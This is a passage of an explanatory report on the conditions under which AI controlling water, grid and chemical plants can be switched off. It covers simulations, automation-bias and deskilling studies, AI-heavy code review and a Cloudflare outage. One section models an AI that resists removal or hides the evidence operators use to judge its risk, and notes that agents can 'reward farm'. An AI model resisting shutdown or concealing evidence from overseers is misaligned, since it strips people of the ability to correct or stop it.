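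Liability can make operators take account of harm to others. If the waterworks had to pay for the whole accident, its H would rise from 100 back to 1,000. Its threshold would fall from 1% to 0.1% with a trained operator on call, and from 55% to 10% without a fallback. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the waterworks could pay at most 300 units, its threshold without a fallback would be about 22%, even if a court would hold it responsible for all 1,000. Liability for outages also raises C, so a law that punishes interruptions more reliably than contaminated water could encourage operators to leave a suspect model on.

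Refusing useful automation can also cause harm. Suppose dosing by hand causes a serious accident once in 100 years and the model causes one in 500. Permanently removing the model would then add 8 units a year in expected harm. Mark Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University in the United States, argues in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* that the efficiency gains are too significant to abandon AI, and that some modern infrastructure is complex enough to need it. But he also calls manual overrides, independent monitoring and clear fallback protocols essential. Even when there is good reason to use the model, operators should keep the ability to run the works without it.

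### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement is about pace. If utilities delegate slowly, they can learn how often a model fails while they still have experienced staff, which eases Collingridge's dilemma. If they delegate within a year or two, those staff may leave before the model has been tested in a severe flood. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also treats the expected speed of progress as a main dividing line between experts. Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to what the paper calls the replacement doctrine, the view that AI will take over many human tasks without fundamentally reshaping civilisation.

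The sides also disagree about whether fallbacks will last under competition. Kulveit and colleagues think that the more value people give up to keep a safeguard, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in regulators. The answer probably varies by sector, because some fallbacks are much easier to inspect than others. For example, a regulator can more easily ask a waterworks to run by hand for a night than ask a bank to screen every card payment by hand.

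Neither of these disputes requires a hostile AI. The 10% threshold depends only on p, H and C, none of which describes the AI's goals. An ordinary dosing model with no representation of its own off switch can become too disruptive to stop, and so can the old-fashioned software that Weizenbaum described.

Whether an AI would resist removal is a separate question. Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents that preserve themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki say that continued operation could help a system complete its task, but that it doesn't follow that every capable AI must resist intervention. Resistance can be added to the calculation as r, the probability that an attempt to stop the AI fails. If a failed attempt still costs C and leaves the danger unchanged, operators will try to stop the AI when

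p > C / ((1 − r) × H).

If the AI defeats half of all attempts to stop it (r = 50%), the threshold doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2% with a trained operator on call and from 10% to 20% without a fallback. Losing the fallback has a far larger effect in this example, raising the threshold a hundredfold. A capable agent might have more effect than this comparison suggests, because it could also hide the evidence operators use to estimate p. If the waterworks can run by hand, staff could still cut the power to such an agent without cutting off the town's water.

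## Simulations of AI operating power grids and industrial plants

An operator deciding whether to switch off an AI needs an estimate of p, the chance that it will cause a serious accident. To estimate p without risking real accidents, researchers can give an AI control of a simulated power grid or chemical plant, break equipment on purpose and count the failures. They can also simulate many companies adopting AI at once, which no utility could test by itself.

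### When more of a grid's operators use AI

At RAND, an American research organisation, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, modelled an electricity grid as a game. Some players run generators and choose how much power to produce. The others, called load aggregators, supply consumers and choose how much demand to take on. A generator that produces an amount P receives the payoff

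u = −(αP² + βP) − λ × |demand + losses − generation|.

The first part is the cost of production, where α and β are constants. The second is a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand across the whole grid, with λ large enough that players can't ignore the penalty. Aggregators face the same penalty but earn a benefit from consumption instead of paying for production. The researchers tracked the whole grid's welfare, which is total benefits minus production costs and the penalty.

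At each step, the model picks one player at random to reconsider its choice, unless a simulated network failure has cut that player off. The player takes action a with a probability given by the softmax rule:

Pr(a) = exp[T × u(a)] / Σ exp[T × u(b)].

u(a) is the payoff from a if everyone else acts as before, and the sum covers every action b open to the player. T is the exploration parameter. At T = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as T rises the player becomes more likely to take the action with the highest payoff. Some exploration is useful because a move that looks worse now may lead to a better arrangement later.

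AI-enabled players choose from all possible actions. The others choose only from actions close to their current one, on the assumption that people can't evaluate every option and may prefer to avoid large swings. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 players of each type and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

With few AI-enabled players, welfare rose to nearly zero, the best value the grid reached, though slowly when there was only one AI-enabled player of each type. With more AI-enabled players, welfare rose faster, but more runs then fell to a much worse stable state, at about −4.5 million in the model's units. When the researchers ran the basic model without their changes, no run that settled in that state recovered.

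An invented example shows how a wider choice can do this. Suppose a generator ought to produce 50 megawatts (MW), and its payoff falls by 1 for every 10 MW it misses by. With AI it can choose any multiple of 10 from 0 to 100, and without AI only 40, 50 or 60. At T = 2, the softmax rule gives these probabilities:

| Distance from the best output | Payoff | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 0 | 78.7% | 76.2% |
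| 10 MW | −1 | 21.3% | 20.6% |
| 20 MW | −2 | Impossible | 2.8% |
| 30 MW or more | −3 to −5 | Impossible | 0.4% |

The player with AI and the one without find the best output about equally often. But the one with AI misses by at least 30 MW about once in 230 turns, and neighbours who can move only 10 MW at a time need three turns to make up for it. If 20 players share 1,000 turns and the grid returns to balance before each turn, the chance of at least one such miss is about 35% when two players have AI and about 99% when all 20 do.

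Tapia and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. The next player can usually offset a small mistake, but after a large one, that player may already be at its own limit or may make another mistake.

When the researchers also confined the AI-enabled players to nearby actions, the runs settled at a stable value of about −970,000. This is far better than the bad state but much worse than the grid's average of about −15,000 with few adopters. The researchers suggest that a looser limit might reduce performance less. Engineers can also put such limits on real controllers.

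All this is weak evidence about any real grid. RAND published the study as a working paper, which doesn't require formal peer review. Tapia and colleagues tested one algorithm and only partly reproduced the 2020 model it came from, by Wang and colleagues, which didn't have the second, near-zero outcome. The study's model doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures, so it can't produce a blackout. The paper is also inconsistent about which level of adoption did best. It gives three players of each type in one place and six in another, although elsewhere six is the level at which runs start to go wrong.

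None of the players in the RAND team's simulation contains a learned model. In the model by Wang and colleagues, every player could choose from all actions. The RAND team left some players unrestricted, called them AI-enabled, and limited the rest to a narrower range, so the experiment tests the effect of how wide a range of actions players have. The team also tested three other advantages that AI might bring: more frequent decisions, fewer communication failures and a higher T. None did any harm. But all players in the test of more frequent decisions had the narrow range, so it doesn't show what would happen if fast players could also make large moves.

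In the working paper, operators without AI have a stabilising effect because their mistakes stay small. A later RAND article attributes the decline partly to these operators, saying they "struggled to make sense" of the others' moves, but the model's players only compare payoffs and are never confused.

### What AI might add in a cold week

RAND's other modelling of AI on the grid is more encouraging. In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) used a simulation program called PyPSA to estimate how several kinds of AI would affect an electricity system during one very cold week in Europe. In the simulation, AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours hardly changed prices, but it improved reserves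 and prevented sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence that AI on the grid side of the customer's meter was effective, though they thought their method might be why. They also found that combining applications didn't necessarily improve overall energy security.

These results are consistent with the game model. The cold-week model estimates the benefit of software that works, and the game shows one way many players' choices could go wrong together. The same grid could experience both the benefit and a failure. If its operator came to rely on the doubled reserves and let an old power station close, a faulty update to the building software during a cold week would remove the reserves when the grid needed them.

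### Competitions to run a grid

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually called an agent, by letting it try actions and rewarding good results. Operators cannot let an untrained agent learn this way on a live network. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the French transmission operator RTE therefore built an open simulator, Grid2Op, and started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The first competition, in 2019, used a network with 14 substations.

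*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the much harder 2020 edition of the competition, which attracted more than 300 participants. An agent had to run a simulated network for a simulated week, making a decision every five minutes, or 2,016 in total. It could change the output of power stations, which was expensive, or reroute power by switching connections at the substations, which was cheap but offered more than 70,000 possible actions. If a line stayed overloaded too long, it disconnected and its power shifted to other lines. The run ended as soon as any consumer lost power.

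In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy differed from what the agents had seen in training. The organisers scored each agent on 24 test weeks. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching an agent that never acted scored 0, and finishing the week scored 80. Agents could earn up to 20 more points by reducing costs further, but none did.

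A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with averages of 59.26 and 51.06. The organisers called some of its agent's moves "seemingly super-human". In the first track, however, there were nine weeks out of 24 that no agent finished, almost all of them in winter, when demand was highest and a blackout would do the most harm. In the second track, the seven weeks that no agent finished all had a high share of renewables. Some had 32%, slightly above the 30% maximum in the training data.

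All of the top ten agents in both tracks, including the learned ones, checked proposed moves in the simulator before making them. The agent that placed second in the renewables track, with 49.32 points, used no machine learning. It simulated the effect of each of 200 sensible actions and picked one. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents could teach operators new ways to use a network, and they expected AI to assist operators rather than replace them.

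Progress after 2020 was uneven. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reported that the best agents still failed more than 30% of the competition's test scenarios. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) compared several agents on the 2022 competition's network. A "greedy" agent, which tries the available actions in simulation and takes the best, averaged about 38 points, and its score varied by about four points between repetitions. A new agent that learned by imitating the greedy one did 17% better. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the greedy method is also slow, because trying every option takes a great deal of computing time.

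The best recent result comes from the small network, which has 14 substations. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for board games, which looks ahead through many possible sequences of moves. At its best, their agent kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of a 28-day simulation, compared with 10.5% for an agent that did nothing. It did best with the simplest reward, which depended only on whether the grid stayed running.

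The 98.43% survival rate measures the share of simulated time that the grid kept running. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about one run in 32 ended in a blackout, or one every two and a half years of simulated operation. The simulated grid is also small, while a real transmission network has thousands of nodes. Zetto and colleagues present the small grid as a place to study the method before anyone tries it on larger ones, and they conclude that reinforcement learning needs help from rules specific to power grids.

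Larger simulated grids are still difficult for AI to operate. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), developed with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany, sets 39 tasks on networks of up to 118 substations. Each task lasts a month, and some versions include operators' safety rules, such as keeping lines within their limits. A single substation in the larger networks can have more than 65,000 configurations. The paper reports that existing methods struggle under these conditions, and that adding a few rules that operators ordinarily use, such as reconnecting a line when possible and otherwise leaving a healthy grid alone, drastically improved every algorithm tested.

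### Language models in simulated plants

Language models have general knowledge but no practice on the particular plant, so researchers usually pair them with conventional software. *GridMind* (2025) describes language model agents that call standard programs to calculate power flows on test grids of 14 to 300 nodes. The quality of the solutions hardly depended on which language model the agents used, since the conventional programs did the arithmetic. But an agent can call the right program and still do poor engineering. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), Mylonas, Foti and colleagues had agents look for equipment failures that would endanger a grid and propose remedies, while a hidden evaluator recalculated the physics. The agents differed in how well they found the worst failures, whether they wasted checks on repeated tests, and whether they backed their reports with evidence.

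*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) reports the most informative test on a chemical plant. The test used a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, with ordinary automatic controls, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions that the AI agents could not bypass. It covered 20 scenarios with one or more faults, such as a failed pump. When nobody intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of them, at an assumed loss of $399,000.

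An agent in this design diagnoses the fault, looks up the plant's equipment and proposes an action, such as starting a spare pump. The researchers compared several ways of checking the proposal before the plant carried it out, including simulating its effects, applying fixed rules about evidence, permissions and procedures, and having a language model judge it. With checks, agents built on three of the four language models cut the number of stops to between five and eight and recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss.

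With the fourth model, the small Llama 3.2 3B, the agent let the plant stop 13 times with no check, 7 times with the fixed rules and 15 times with the language model judge. Adding such a judge as a safeguard could therefore increase stoppages. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant running, so even a perfect agent limited to one action would have failed.

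These figures measure saved production more than safety. A stop is often the protective system working as intended, and the agent makes that stop unnecessary. The baseline of 18 stops also comes from an unattended plant, whereas in a real one a trained operator would start the spare pump. Without a comparison with such operators, the test can't show whether the agent is better than the people it might replace.

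Language models can also act as the controller. In an earlier simulation, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) found that a language model performed about as well as a PID controller, the standard industrial controller, which corrects a process based on the size, duration and rate of change of its error. The language model depended heavily on a loop that rejected invalid plans and prompted the model for new ones. Matching a PID controller is a modest success, because PID controllers are cheap and fast, and engineers have well-established ways to analyse them.

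A language model can also write the controller's program and then take no further part in running the plant. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such programs in simulated factories on 100 tasks, including moving and handling materials. Programs that passed an initial check of their format, inputs and outputs still failed tasks or broke safety conditions once the simulated machines began to respond.

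### From the simulator to a working plant

A failure in simulation is useful evidence, because no utility should give a national grid to an agent that can't keep a 14-substation one running. Simulation also lets researchers repeat the same fault with different controllers, which is how they could see that the judge made matters worse in the acetone plant. An operator of a real plant sees each emergency only once and can't find out what another decision would have done.

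Success in these simulations is weaker evidence than failure, partly because there are few tests. If an agent passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An agent that had finished all 24 of RTE's test weeks could therefore still fail in up to about one week in eight. More tests would lower this limit, but only for weeks like the ones the organisers generated.

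The simulator may also model the plant inaccurately. When Vyas and Mercangöz checked actions by simulation, they deliberately used the same equations for the check as for the plant. The check's predictions therefore matched the plant perfectly, which let them compare checks without another source of error. In service, pipes clog and valves wear, so the check would wrongly approve some actions because its model was out of date. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a way to adapt a controller to the differences between a simulation and real hardware. A language model proposes changes, and each must pass a safety check in simulation before it is applied. This catches many bad suggestions, but not one that is dangerous because of something the simulation leaves out.

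Agents may also do badly on anything their reward doesn't measure. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) calls this "reward farming". For example, an agent rewarded only for keeping the grid running has no incentive to avoid overusing the switches. Grid2Op limits how often an agent can operate the same equipment, but Marchesini and colleagues note that engineers disagree about how often real switches can operate without wearing out. An agent could therefore score well over a simulated month while using the equipment in a way that would damage it over several years.

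Specialists in using language models for control are cautious for similar reasons. *From Detection to Action* (2026) concludes that the models cannot yet handle faults well enough to be deployed in safety-critical plants. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, finds that language models acting as direct controllers come with no guarantees, and it calls current evaluations "simulation-bound". It does cite a greenhouse test on live plants, but conditions there change slowly and a late decision does little harm.

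Most of these simulations also leave out human operators. RTE's 2020 competition ended each run at the first loss of supply, so its scores don't show whether people could have taken over a few minutes earlier, or how long they would have needed to restore power.

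## Studies of the people who supervise automated systems

Simulations without operators do not test whether people would notice a controller's mistake or could run the plant after switching the controller off. Researchers have tested both abilities in hospitals, flight and driving simulators, software companies and nuclear control rooms.

### Skill when the automation is off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using such a system, but only on some days, as part of a larger trial. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the examinations that doctors did without AI in roughly the three months before the change and the three months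 after it.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Something other than AI may have caused the drop in detection rates, though, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible causes.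 The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which would also happen if those centres' earlier results had been partly luck.

Two other results in the paper suggest that lost skill may not be the full explanation. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). And when the doctors had the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but if the AI was helping, the rate should have risen. A heavier workload or a change in patients might have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

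A Norwegian trial followed doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
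|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds in the first phase, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a loss that large but do not rule out a smaller one. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI. The inexperienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

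Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain lost skill after they stop using AI. Even a temporary loss of skill would matter at a waterworks, where the danger is greatest on the first night without the model. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a third study, is more reassuring. In that study, doctors' detection rates without AI held up over three years, although doctors may improve for other reasons in that time.

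Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step or recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, and nobody had tested the pilots before they got used to the automation.

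Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found a loss of manual flying skill when they measured precision. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly an instrument approach manually in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. However, the study compared different pilots, who may also have differed in ways other than practice.

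Control-room operators mostly type in settings, so the loss of thinking skills that Casner and colleagues observed is probably more relevant to them than a loss of manual steering skills.

### Noticing a wrong answer

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms by how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers.

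The fall somewhat overstates the harm because it compares wrong advice with correct advice, which may account for some of the 80%. A comparison with readers who had no advice would be fairer. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. The same review describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

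Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because they give fluent reasons for their advice. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* presents the trial as a test of whether training protects doctors who are free to ignore the model. Physicians who received deliberately wrong recommendations diagnosed less accurately than those who received error-free ones, so training protected them only partly at best.

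Distrust doesn't always lead people to reject bad advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. By contrast, a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, which the pilot's report discusses, found that they relied on correct advice more than on incorrect advice but relied little on the AI overall. The two groups differed in profession and task, and clinicians may respond differently to short written cases than they would in a busy clinic.

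Researchers also have to make an AI wrong fairly often, or they would have few errors to study. In contrast, a good dosing model might make one dangerous mistake in thousands of decisions. An operator who has approved every request for months may be less alert than a radiologist who sees several errors in an afternoon, so these experiments could understate how hard it is to catch errors in a control room. But a real operator has more at stake than a volunteer and can often check the AI's advice against another instrument.

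### When a person and an AI do worse together

Many organisations assume that a person plus an AI will do better than either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

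Combinations of people and AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of scores for the better one working alone.

The result depended on which of the two was better. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI beat people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks:

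| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging when the AI is wrong. This is a problem for supervision, because utilities have the strongest reason to install a model that outperforms their staff.

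However, average accuracy is a poor measure of a safety supervisor. Suppose a dosing model dangerously under-doses 10 times in 10,000 decisions. An operator catches 8 of these errors but also changes 50 good doses. Together they make 52 errors instead of 10, so the operator has made things worse by the measure in the meta-analysis. But if a missed under-dose does more than about six times as much harm as a needless change, the town is better off with the operator. The experiments mostly scored accuracy, error or quality and did not give extra weight to rare disasters.

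The individual results also varied widely. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the person and the AI each did the parts they were better at. Those three showed a small average gain that was not statistically significant.

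### Time to take over

Driving studies provide the largest set of measurements of how fast people take back control from a machine. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in which an automated car handed control to its driver. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road.

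These times are usually measured up to the driver's first action, which may come before the driver has the car properly under control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in a driving simulator that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. Most such experiments also use short drives, during which participants may expect something to happen, so someone an hour into a dull commute could be slower.

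Industrial operators face a different task because they must first work out what has gone wrong. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments on various kinds of automation and found that more automation improved routine performance, but people coped worse when it failed, especially if it chose actions as well as presenting information. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for this trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator and did not find it.

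Professional training might explain the difference, or the experiment might have been too small to detect the effect. Studies with licensed operators usually have small samples because there are few operators and their plants need them on shift. Both papers concern conventional automation, which operators can predict more easily than a learned model.

### Checking what AI produces

Software companies have the clearest records of what happens when an AI produces more than people can check. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within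 a year.

Over ten months, output among the 564 developers active for at least three months rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not have caused all of this increase, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. The more cautious estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

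Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

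The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A flat revert rate is reasonable evidence that the company was not shipping a wave of obviously broken code. It says much less about whether anyone understood the code. Before a developer reverts a change, someone has to notice the fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of patching it. Roughly,

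revert rate = share of changes with a fault × chance that someone traces the fault × chance that they undo the change.

The revert rate could stay steady even as faults increase, if developers understand the code less and so trace a smaller share of the faults. Suppose 4% of changes have a fault, developers trace half of the faults, and they undo half of those changes. The revert rate is 1%. If 8% of changes have a fault and developers trace only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with an untraced fault has tripled from 2% to 6%. The study did not test whether developers could explain or repair the code without AI, and He and colleagues say that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems.

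There are also signs that people were still paying attention. At the same company, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author and took about 20% longer to get through review. The company was unusual because it had no limit on its spending on AI tools and had many new programs, where the gains were largest. A utility with 20-year-old control software might gain less speed and face a different review problem.

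Evidence from other projects is mixed, partly because researchers count differently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged changes by people working with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates a rate for each project first, so that the largest projects don't dominate, and finds that the typical project merges almost nothing without review. Among projects that do skip reviews, agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed 69% of the time, compared with 25% for their bug fixes. Developers seem to be deliberately focusing their reviews on changes where a mistake would matter more.

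*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' changes faster than human ones on average, but changes by four of the five agents drew more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 332 active code repositories and found that people were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes. The gap was not consistent when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, but human comments per thousand lines fell over time under every weighting.

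### Explanations, warnings, practice and displays

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together, although explanations seem a natural way to help people catch a model's errors. Many financial firms already use explanation methods.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found a possible reason. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants had both, the pair tended to do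 better (g = 0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Explanations may help only after people have seen how often similar ones turned out to be wrong.

No experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Feedback also has to be prompt and accurate. A dosing operator sees the analyser's reading half an hour after a change and could learn a lot from it, but an engineer who accepts a model's advice about which transformer to replace may never find out whether the old one would have failed.

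In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students with an average age of 18 classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from an AI. Some learned beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some heard nothing about its accuracy. Warning people about errors reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias. The result may not hold for professionals supervising real systems on a night shift, though, and the clinicians in the chest X-ray study followed bad advice despite a warning.

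The evidence for practice is more encouraging. Pilots who had recently flown by hand flew more accurately, and drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment did so faster the next time. Neither finding shows how much practice a control-room operator would need. Casner's results suggest that practice should include diagnosis and planning as well as manual control, because those two skills had declined more.

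Changes to displays and alarms have had mixed results. In the pooled driving studies, drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone. A loud alarm can get an operator to the screen in seconds, but the operator still has to find the fault. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) tested displays that showed nuclear operators more of what the automation was doing, and found that the benefit depended on the design.

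None of these measures gives reviewers more time. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review, and decide in advance which changes can skip it. In a control room, a model might make small changes to the dose without approval so that the operator can focus on large or unusual ones.

### How far these settings resemble a control room

In clinics, as in control rooms, trained professionals make consequential judgements with AI advice on a screen. But the Polish doctors still examined patients without AI every week. If even they lost some skill, an operator who hasn't dosed by hand for six years has probably lost more. Finding a polyp also depends mostly on looking, and doctors have no equivalent of the hand sample, which a water operator could use to find out within 20 minutes that the model is wrong.

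Pilots are probably the closest match to utility operators. They are licensed, work in teams, follow procedures and rarely meet a real emergency. They must also train in simulators, so a utility that doesn't train its operators in the same way should expect worse results than those found in studies of pilots.

Driving is a poor match for control-room work. A driver is usually alone, may have no special training in automation and can see the hazard through the windscreen, whereas a control-room operator might have to infer a fault from three readings that disagree. The response times from driving studies are best treated as a minimum for how long a person takes to respond to a clear alarm.

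The software company comes closest to a control room in which staff approve a stream of AI recommendations. The outage reviewers at the California grid operator CAISO are in a similar position, but their AI doesn't generate the 500 requests a day, so making it faster won't increase that number. Each reviewer's workload would rise only if CAISO used the time saved to reduce the number of reviewers.

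A utility can also test its own staff. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see and record how many the screeners catch. A waterworks could do the same on a training simulator by mixing a few wrong doses into a long run of sensible ones. It could repeat the test each year to see whether its operators are noticing fewer of the wrong doses.

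## Incident reports from automated and AI-dependent systems

Incident reports cover unplanned faults in services that people were relying on, whereas studies of supervision use faults that researchers planted. Detailed first-hand reports exist for two recent incidents, an internet outage in November 2025 and a mass stoppage of driverless taxis a month later. An oversized file caused the outage, and a queue for human help caused much of the stoppage. A wrong prediction by an AI model was not the main problem in either incident.

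### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. It stores copies of pages and filters out attacks, so when it fails, sites go offline even if their own servers are working. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. Website owners can use the scores to block bots.

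The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. In its report on the outage, Cloudflare (2025) explained that it generates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on its network, because attackers change their tactics quickly. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file had never specified which of two sets of tables it wanted, because until then it could see only one. It now listed features from both. The file exceeded the software's limit of 200 features, and the program that handles web traffic crashed. (The usual number was about 60, so a file that merely doubled, as the report puts it, would still have been within the limit.)

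Visitors began to see error pages at about 11:20, although the timeline in the same report gives 11:28. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, recorded failures from about 11:30.

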